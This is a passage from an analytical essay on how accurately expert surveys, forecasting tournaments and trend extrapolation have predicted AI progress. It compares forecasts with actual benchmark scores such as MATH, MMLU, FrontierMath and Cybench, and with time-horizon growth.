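| Every milestone takes 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every milestone takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Actual forecasts | 0.21 |
| Every milestone comes 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every milestone comes 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

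Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well, since they would have done worse if they had been generally more optimistic or more pessimistic. This is good evidence that they judged the overall pace correctly. They were worse at judging which milestones would come first. Someone who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met, but had no idea which nine, would have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts. The experts look better when compared with the shuffled score, but Levermore shuffled the dates only once. With his rounding, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

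The result also depends on a few debatable judgments. Levermore judged that AI could not yet earn high marks for a high school history essay. If he had judged that it could, the experts' score would have been 0.24, no better than the version with slightly earlier dates.

### What went wrong in 2022

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar comparison for the 2016 survey, using the year by which the experts gave each milestone a 50% chance. He counted six milestones that came early and six that came late. Only one result fell outside the experts' 90% range, because AI had not yet won at Angry Birds and they had been almost sure it would by then.

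The 2022 respondents did much worse. Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that within months of the survey, ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached several milestones the experts had expected to take years, including the history essay. Alexander's tables show how the forecasts changed between the two surveys.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
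| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | not by 2023 |

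Alexander counted nine milestones from the 2022 survey that came earlier than expected and none that came on time or late. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the experts expected milestones and the order in which AI reached them.

Three of the nine had happened before the survey began. AI Impacts kept them so the questions would match those of 2016, and some respondents may have assumed that anything on the list was still unsolved. But that assumption can't explain the other six. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and reached five more milestones, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

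The count of nine to none still exaggerates the bias, because by 2023 a milestone forecast for 2027 could have arrived early but could not yet be late. A fairer test compares the number of early arrivals with the number the experts' probabilities implied. If AI had had a 10% chance of reaching each of the other 29 milestones by 2023, it should have reached about three. It reached six, but five of those came from ChatGPT, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

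Alexander attributes the contrast between the surveys to people choosing a distance in time that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. He relates this to Platt's law, a joke that human-level AI is always about thirty years away. The surveys were six years apart, so if an event happened a few months after the second, someone who answered "six years" both times would look prescient in the first survey and foolish in the second. Between the surveys, the expected dates for the 32 milestones moved later by a median of three years. The shift would have been zero if people had kept to the same calendar dates, and six years if they had kept the same distance.

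This also casts doubt on the 2016 survey's success, because some of its dates may have been right by luck. But the headline forecast for when machines could do every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022, so respondents didn't treat every question this way.

The surveys have since been much further off about mathematics. The median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, about forty years ahead of the first forecast and eleven ahead of the second. However, the experts surveyed in 2016 had given this milestone a 10% chance within ten years.

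### The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023

Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which surveyed AI researchers saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year in the previous six years. The most likely reason for the larger shift is that respondents had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues also mention Google's Bard, the first Claude models, and two widely publicised letters about AI safety.

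The researchers ruled out two other explanations for the shift. Adding four more conferences and journals had no notable effect on the answers. The way AI Impacts worded the question could not alone explain the shift either. The half of respondents who estimated the probability for set periods tend to give later dates than the other half, but in 2023 even they put the 50% point 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years for both halves combined in 2022. But the researchers did not ask people why they had changed their minds, and mostly different people answered each time, so the link to ChatGPT remains a guess.

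The 13-year shift also reflects a fairly small change in probability, because the average curve is so flat. In the 2023 survey, the curve reached 50% in 2047 but did not reach 80% until 2110. A straight line between those points gives a chance of about 56% by 2060, the year that had a 50% chance in the previous survey. The real curve probably bends, so the figure may be a few points higher. The chance by 2060 therefore rose by perhaps six to ten percentage points between the surveys.

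The dates for individual tasks moved much less. The 32 tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Most of these tasks were expected within about ten years, where the curves rise steeply, so the same increase in optimism changes the date by less. The curve for automating every occupation is even flatter, reaching 80% only in 2843, and its 50% date moved 48 years earlier.

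### Why the answers are unstable

Small changes in a question's wording can affect forecasts more than a year of AI progress does. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers to the 2023 survey before any curve fitting.

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| How many years until the chance is 50%? | 20 years | 70 years |
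| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
| What is the chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations)? | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked for the year when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task gave a date 20 years away. Those asked for the chance of this within 20 years said 30%, and they reached 50% only at 40 years. AI Impacts assigned people to the two versions at random, so the wording almost certainly caused the difference. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate and give them equal weight. The effect is less consistent for single milestones. Levermore checked ten milestones from 2016 and found that asking for a chance instead of a year gave a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

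The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is harder to excuse. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation. Yet the 50% dates for the two have been more than sixty years apart in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Before answering the occupation question, respondents have to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that will be among the last to be automated. Some may think of physical work only when they imagine occupations, or confuse what machines could do with what employers would adopt. Alexander's simpler explanation is that many respondents design vision systems or robot arms, have never considered the question before and make up an answer on the spot.

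AI Impacts, which runs the survey, calls experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" in its methods *FAQ* and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It also points out that the answers vary so widely that most individual experts must be far off, whatever happens. The average could still be accurate, but only if the errors cancel out.

A low response rate could bias the average. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague, and its 15% response rate is high for a survey sent to about 20,000 people. But it did find that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected machines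 to manage every task 11 years sooner than everyone else. Correcting for this would make the headline date a little earlier.

Adamczewski found that errors from the curve fitting barely affect the average across all respondents, although they can distort individual answers badly. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

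How the curves are combined matters more. Suppose nine experts put the chance of something by 2040 at 1% and a tenth expert puts it at 91%. The mean is 10%, but the median is 1%. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be useless, because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean answer for when there would be a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated was 784,000 years.

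Adamczewski prefers the median, though with very low confidence that it is better, and he merges the task and occupation questions. Using the same survey, this gives a 50% date of 2073, 26 years later than the published date of 2047 for tasks. He also found far more reports of the 2047 date than of the much later one for occupations, so the public has mostly heard the earlier date.

Surveys by other groups don't settle which is right. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, well before the 2061 of the first ESPAI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the LEAP panel's 2026 median for artificial general intelligence was 2050. LEAP defines this as outperforming the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person. That excludes robotics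 and allows a much higher price, so it seems easier than doing every task more cheaply than people. Yet LEAP's date is three years later than the one AI researchers gave in 2023, despite the progress in between.

### Forecasts that came too early

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists many expert forecasts that were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The archive collects only failures, so it can't show how common they were. It also includes Moravec's forecast for 2010, though Christiano and Cotra thought people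 had misread it.

In the best-known recent example, Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had won the ImageNet contest, forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, along with three forecasts for 2025: that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human, and that AI agents would join the workforce. Of the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026, only the one that AI would win an Olympiad gold came true.

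These forecasters knew the field as well as anyone in the ESPAI, but the site deliberately picks the loudest public predictions, and people who make those tend to expect rapid progress. A typical conference author answering a private questionnaire has less reason to be bold. Hinton's error also resembles those in the survey, because automating a job requires much more than doing well on its most measurable task, just as folding laundry requires more than recognising a shirt.

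How people grade such forecasts also affects the totals. Lee reports that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, scored its own ten predictions for the past year as two right, five partly right and three wrong. A prediction with several conditions had to meet all of them to count as right. Counting the partly right predictions as right would have raised the score from two out of ten to seven.

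### Slow bias and noise

The surveys' forecasts were very noisy and tended to be too late, most clearly for language, programming and mathematics. In Levermore's scoring, most of the milestones that AI reached sooner than experts thought likely were in these subjects, as were most of the early arrivals in 2022. The 2024 respondents repeated the mistake in mathematics, giving a median date of about 2054 for solving a famous open problem. For games and robotics, the forecasts tended to be too early. In 2016 the two errors nearly cancelled, so the experts predicted the number of milestones accurately without knowing which ones AI would reach.

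For more distant dates, noise is the larger problem. Asking more people doesn't remove it, because it comes from the wording, which is the same for everyone who reads a given version of a question. With 2,778 respondents, the 2023 survey measured the average answer to each version precisely, but the answers to the two versions still differed by a factor of two on when machines would be able to do every task.

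The view that people overcount surprises is therefore right about the 2016 survey as a whole, but not about language models. Making every date earlier would not have fixed the forecasts, because in 2022 it would have improved the one for history essays but worsened the one for Angry Birds, which was already expected by 2024.

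## How forecasting tournaments did on language-model benchmarks

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, whereas AI Impacts paid researchers for answering its survey regardless of how accurate they were. Tournament participants give probabilities for a measurable result on a fixed date, and many have years of practice. If carelessness or vague questions caused most of the surprise, these forecasters should have done much better than the surveyed researchers, and should at least have beaten a straight-line extrapolation of past scores.

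### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform where experienced forecasters compete for money. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a probability for every possible range of scores. Hypermind designed its payment rule so that people would earn most, on average, by reporting what they believed.

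Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, tested language models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, GPT-3 scored 44% when MMLU came out in September 2020, most other models did little better than guessing, and expert level was about 90%. MATH is a set of problems from contests for the best American high school students, with no answers to choose from. Computer science students given an hour and no calculator scored between 40% and 90% on a sample of 20 problems. The best model scored about 7%. Steinhardt's group had created MATH, and at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

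The remaining two benchmarks tested vision. Something Something v2 measures how well programs recognise actions in short videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10 uses small pictures subtly altered to fool the program.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
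| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The forecasters did well on vision, but both language results fell outside their 90% ranges. If those ranges had been accurate and the four results independent, two or more misses would have happened only about 5% of the time.

### What produced the jump on MATH

The MATH score came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. It worked through problems step by step, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts. Planned Obsolescence calls the progress "lumpy" because no published score before Minerva had beaten the original 7%, although Google's paper mentioned an unpublished result of about 20%.

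Google released the paper within a day of the contest's deadline. If it had waited until July, the best published score at the deadline would still have been 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the forecast of 21% for the following year would then have been far too low. The forecasters didn't expect a score above 50% until June 2025, so in either case progress came about three years earlier than they predicted.

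The forecasters seem to have accounted for a trend. Their forecasts for the four years were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%, so the odds of a correct answer would roughly double each year, which is close to a straight line on a log-odds scale. But they had only one published score to start from, so they had no way to estimate the slope.

The one trend the forecasters could have looked up was misleading. The paper that introduced MATH showed accuracy rising very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just larger models. This was partly right, since Minerva used better methods as well as a large model. But a forecaster who extended the paper's trend line would have predicted an even lower score than the Hypermind forecasters did.

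### Steinhardt's explanation

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prize was only $5,000 per benchmark, spread over four years and 60 to 70 people, so the average participant could expect about $20 per question. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions. Its forecasters were also more used to geopolitics than to machine learning.

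He still concluded that the MATH result was surprising. He had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Its forecasters could enter any range they liked, and they gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% by 2026. Eli Lifland, who took part in the Hypermind contest, gave a 40% chance that better software would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range, but a 90% chance that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

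Steinhardt did worse than the forecasters he hired. Their 2021 forecast of 52% for 2025 surprised him, and he wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50%. Few people knew the benchmark better, so knowledge of AI was not enough to make a good forecast. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers expected even slower progress than he did, but hardly any had written down a forecast.

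### The second round

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. He describes the process in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*: he and his research group spent an hour listing considerations, looking up facts, making initial forecasts and revising them after a discussion.

Steinhardt's forecasts did well this time. The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score rose to 86.4%, the 66th percentile. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. For MATH, he had listed possible improvements and could easily imagine a gain of 14 points from them, to about 64%. He had forgotten that newer models would train on more data as well as being larger. But he had also looked at the overall trend, which presumably explains why his final forecast was higher than the list suggested.

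Steinhardt slightly overestimated the MATH score, but he would probably have underestimated it if the rules had allowed a version of the winning system that scored about ten points higher. The rules excluded that version because of the data its developers had trained it on.

By July 2022 each benchmark had two scores about a year and a half apart, just enough to draw a trend line. MATH scores rose from 6.9% to 50.3% and MMLU scores from 44% to 67.5%. The table shows what simple rules would have predicted for June 2023.

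| Rule | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change since June 2022 | 50% | 68% |
| The same gain in points per year | 79% | 81% |
| The same growth in the odds per year | 85% | 78% |
| Actual score | 70% | 86% |

Both trend lines were too high for MATH and too low for MMLU, but they were much closer than assuming no change. In July, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, which was even lower than the two lines and so less accurate, and the actual score was far outside Hypermind's final range. Steinhardt warned at the time that 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing models would already give 74.2%. On MATH, the Hypermind forecasters gave a fairly narrow range that included the result, so they probably did better than the trend lines.

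Training compute might have been a better basis for forecasting MMLU scores. A commenter on Steinhardt's forecasts compared the share of wrong answers with training compute. An older model, RoBERTa, got 72.1% wrong after about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, and GPT-3.5 got 30% wrong after about 3.1 × 10²³. A straight line through these two points on a log-log plot predicts that GPT-4, at an estimated 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, would get 15.8% wrong. This is a score of 84%, two points below its actual score. But the commenter made the comparison after GPT-4 came out, and a forecaster in 2022 would have had to guess how much compute its developers would use.

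Progress on MATH stayed far ahead of the first Hypermind forecasts. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked forecasters on the website Metaculus to predict the best score by the start of 2025. The best score by then was 94.8%, while the Hypermind forecasters had predicted 52% for six months later.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the XPT, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered the same questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics from June to October 2022. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated and forecast again. Participants could earn money for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

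*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, far more than people spend on most surveys. However, they had 59 questions to debate, so the AI benchmarks got only a small part of that time.

The Forecasting Research Institute has published the probabilities that each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. One of the questions was about QuALITY, a benchmark that tests whether a model understands long passages of text.

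| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On every question, experts assigned the actual outcome at least twice the probability that superforecasters did, but never more than 50%.

The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH relied on outdated information. They put their 95th percentile for 2024 at 55%, although Minerva had reached 50% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt suggests that they may have run out of time, and that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited the Hypermind results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", but the group's revised forecasts were still too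 low.

Some people also had information they could not have gotten from trend lines. A participant in both contests withdrew from the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score months before it was public. If others with inside knowledge stayed in, that knowledge may explain part of the experts' lead.

### The Olympiad forecasts

The Math Olympiad gold medal was the least expected of the four outcomes. OpenAI and then Google DeepMind announced unofficial golds in July 2025, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got a perfect score a year later.

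Metaculus forecasters also expected an Olympiad gold to take longer than it did. After Minerva appeared in 2022, their forecast reportedly fell from ten years to seven, which was still about four years too long.

Trend extrapolation would have been little help in 2022, when Christiano wrote in his disagreement with Yudkowsky that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. After the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, someone argued online that METR's time horizons had made the gold-medal result predictable. Three doublings take a horizon from 20 minutes to 160, and contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem. Another reader objected that this did not mean anyone had predicted the result. XPT forecasters could not have consulted the trend anyway, because METR first published it in March 2025, more than two years after the tournament closed.

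### Forecasts of spending

Participants had a much clearer trend to follow when they forecast spending on AI training. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their answers with Epoch AI's estimates.

| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current spending on a training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth | 34% to 91.4% | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |

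Over eight years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 2.3, while growth of 91.4% multiplies it by 180. Both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. At the 3.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI now reports, the cost would rise from $60 million to $180 million in less than a year.

This is better evidence of a neglected trend than the MATH forecasts are, because people already had several years of spending data. Discussion didn't correct the mistake. A reader of Planned Obsolescence found in the tournament's records that experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after debating with superforecasters, who raised theirs only slightly. Both groups might have done better if the experts had kept their first answers.

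### People compared with simple algorithms

The Forecasting Research Institute scored XPT participants and two algorithms on the 38 questions with known outcomes. One algorithm assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either algorithm.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. The participants did forecast better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

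These results cover all 38 questions, many of them about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. An algorithm that predicts no change does very well on questions like these. It also does well when people expect progress that doesn't come, as they did with climate technology.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
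| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

A forecast that machines would capture no CO₂ would have been off by only 0.01 million tonnes, compared with 0.31 for the superforecasters and 0.59 for the experts. On the AI benchmarks, predicting no change would have been less accurate than almost any forecast that allowed for progress. We can therefore learn very little about how to forecast AI from the no-change algorithm's good overall record.

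The result for trend extrapolation is more relevant, but the institute's summary doesn't include the algorithms' results on the AI questions alone. The calculation above for MATH and MMLU is a partial substitute. It suggests that straight-line extrapolation would have been more accurate than the most cautious forecasters and less accurate than well-informed ones, although two benchmarks in one year are far too few to be sure.

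### Why caution helped on some questions and hurt on AI

Skilled forecasters usually start from a base rate, or how often similar things have happened before, and adjust it only for good reasons. This works well on world events because most of the changes people ask about don't happen. About 70% of the questions in Metaculus's main feed resolve "no". A forecaster who knew only that and always answered 30% would have an average Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

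The XPT results fit this explanation. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did, which made them more accurate on both climate questions and less accurate on all four AI questions. Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The forecasters' mistake may have been choosing the wrong base rates, rather than using base rates at all. For a new benchmark, the natural comparison is with how quickly scores rose on earlier benchmarks. After the first Hypermind results, one commenter pointed to LAMBADA, an older language test on which the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as Minerva's. The commenter picked this example afterwards, but Epoch AI has since found that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so LAMBADA was probably not unusual. A forecaster who had collected such histories in 2021 would still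 not have predicted 50% for June 2022, but would have had reason to give it more than a tiny chance.

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (Sempere, 2023) argues that superforecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. This may matter for forecasts about 2030 and beyond, but results on MATH and MMLU surprised them within a year or two. Social pressure could also play a part. Another reader of Planned Obsolescence thought superforecasters deferred to each other a lot, which is sensible in a group with an excellent record but makes a shared mistake harder to correct.

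Forecasters have not always underestimated AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions that had resolved by July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that people expected faster progress than they got. This makes it less likely that amateur and professional forecasters are always too cautious about AI, but the questions resolved before the large gains on MATH and MMLU, so they don't show that forecasters were ready for language models.

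### How much four questions can show

If the four AI outcomes in the XPT were independent, multiplying the probabilities in the table would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000 for superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for experts. The results would then favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1.

If one cause, such as faster progress in language models generally, would produce either all four outcomes or none, the chance of all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The results would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

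The second case is probably closer to the truth. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all measure language models, and the systems that won gold at the Olympiad were also language models. The four questions are therefore decent evidence that superforecasters underestimated progress in language models, but weak evidence about their judgement of AI in general. They are even weaker evidence about whose long-term views to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no consistent link between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about existential risk.

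More evidence will come in 2030, when the next large set of XPT questions resolves. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9%. Todd found that in newer forecasts, covering the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did and about as much as the general public.

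## Whether forecasters who extrapolate trends are still surprised

Several groups and individuals who follow AI trends closely published forecasts for 2025 and 2026. They got many benchmarks roughly right but made large errors in both directions, so ignorance of trends is not the only cause of surprise. Almost none of them expected progress to stop. Their errors came mostly from misjudging how steep the trend was or starting from the wrong point on it.

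### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most of the 421 respondents came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The 2023 ESPAI gave 2047 for much the same milestone, so this group expected unusually fast progress.

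| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score known during the survey | Median forecast | Actual, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | real software bugs | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | simple tasks on a computer screen | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | problems from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

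On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by about 30.

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code the AI starts with, and 1 matches a human expert's result. The forecasters expected AI to go from well below the experts to slightly above them within a year, and it did. The match is less exact than it looks because the final 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher.

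The FrontierMath forecast owes much of its accuracy to its timing. When the survey opened, the best score was 2%. OpenAI then announced 24% for o3, and AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that this was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. In log-odds, the step from 2% to 24% was about three and a half times as large as the step from 24% to 40.7% over the next year. The same survey therefore produced a bad miss before the announcement and an almost perfect forecast of the same quantity after it.

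Forecasters made their largest error on Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents wrote and suggested two reasons. Some respondents didn't extend the earlier scores and argued only that the problems were hard. Many also expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that does well in hacking contests might attract scrutiny.

The survey materials probably contributed to the error too. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast of 62% implied that the odds of success would triple. Tripling the odds from 45% would have given a forecast of 71%, so the outdated figure may account for nearly half of the 20-point error.

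A wrong starting point may also explain why the forecasters overshot on SWE-bench Verified. AI Digest later decided not to count o3's 72%, because the model had five attempts at each problem. It put the best valid score at the end of December at 62%. If the odds grew by the same factor that takes 72% to 88%, a score of 62% would rise to 82.5%, less than two points above the actual result. But some respondents had reasoned from an even lower score of 55%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

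Epoch AI initially reported the year-end OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's measured error.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the others but were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades, if they think the benchmarks measure little of what matters.

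### LEAP's forecasts for mathematics and programming

The LEAP panel made worse forecasts for some of the same kinds of test. In August 2025, Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. At least seven months before that, AI Digest's respondents had predicted 40% for the end of 2025. The panel may have worked from a different starting score, but it also had more data, so knowing about AI and having recent results didn't guarantee a better forecast.

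Todd also forecast a FrontierMath score of 97% for 2030. If both forecasts are year-end figures, he expected the odds of a correct answer to grow about 2.9-fold a year. In the nine months from the end of 2025 to September 2026, when the score reached 94%, the odds grew more than 23-fold, about as much as he had expected in three years.

He made a similar mistake on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. He predicted a score of 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. The best model had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

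### LEAP's forecasts for the 80% time horizon

The panel's forecasts for the time horizon are more revealing, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked both how long the 80% horizon would be at the end of 2026 and in what year it would reach eight hours. The table also shows the doubling times these answers imply, measured from 20 April, when the survey opened and the record was 1.5 hours. For answers that give a year, it uses the middle of that year.

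| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Doubling time until then | Median year for eight hours | Doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 | 15 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 | 34 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 | 89 months |

For the rest of 2026, all three groups gave answers close to METR's long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, but their answers for later years implied slower growth. If the experts had continued the trend from 3.4 hours, they would have expected eight hours by about September 2027. The medians come from separate questions, so any given panellist may not have held both views, and some people may have had reasons to expect a slowdown. But the ESPAI found the same kind of inconsistency, and people may again have picked a number of years that sounded reasonable.

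Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May, exceeding the public's forecast. Todd's forecast of 6 hours implies a doubling time of a little over four months from the same starting point. He used the same kind of trend line as the others, but with a steeper slope.

### Todd's scoring of himself and others

By October 2026 Todd had also reviewed the informal figures in his March 2025 article for what would happen by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. He judged about three of them on track and three or four too slow. Three of his formal LEAP forecasts were within his stated ranges, and two, for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too slow.

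Among other forecasters, he found that only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. A reader who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well. This assessment seems generous compared with AI Forecast Ledger, which graded several such predictions as failures. Both can be right, because a forecast that takes three times the stated period to come true misses its deadline but may still be a better guide than a forecast of twenty years.

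One of the boldest predictions by an AI company is close to its deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 statement that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, which is much harder than scoring high on any benchmark in the AI Digest survey.

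Todd also rates *AI 2027* as one of the most accurate forecasts. It is a scenario of very rapid AI progress, written by the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI might automate its own development. The group estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 80%, a milestone that the scenario put two years ahead would take two and a half. The scenario was also faster than the group's median expectations, because it described the single course of events they thought most likely.

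Todd's ranking covers only 18 months, during which progress was unusually fast. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will look good over such a period, whatever their reasoning. A better sign of skill is that Todd identified two mistakes, corrected them by the end of 2025, and found his later forecasts more accurate. But he chose which forecasts to review and scored them himself.

### How much depends on the doubling time

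Forecasters who agree that the time horizon grows exponentially can still disagree widely about how long it will be in a year. The table starts from a time horizon of five hours, roughly the record in January 2026.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Time to reach 167 hours, a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours | 54 hours | 35 months |
| 4 months | 40 hours | 320 hours | 20 months |
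| 3.6 months | 50 hours | about 500 hours | 18 months |

An error in the starting level matters much less than an error in the slope, because it stays the same size while the slope error grows. For example, ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons would be 28–47% longer if its calculation accounted for people's failed attempts at the tasks. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that difference equals one to two months of progress.

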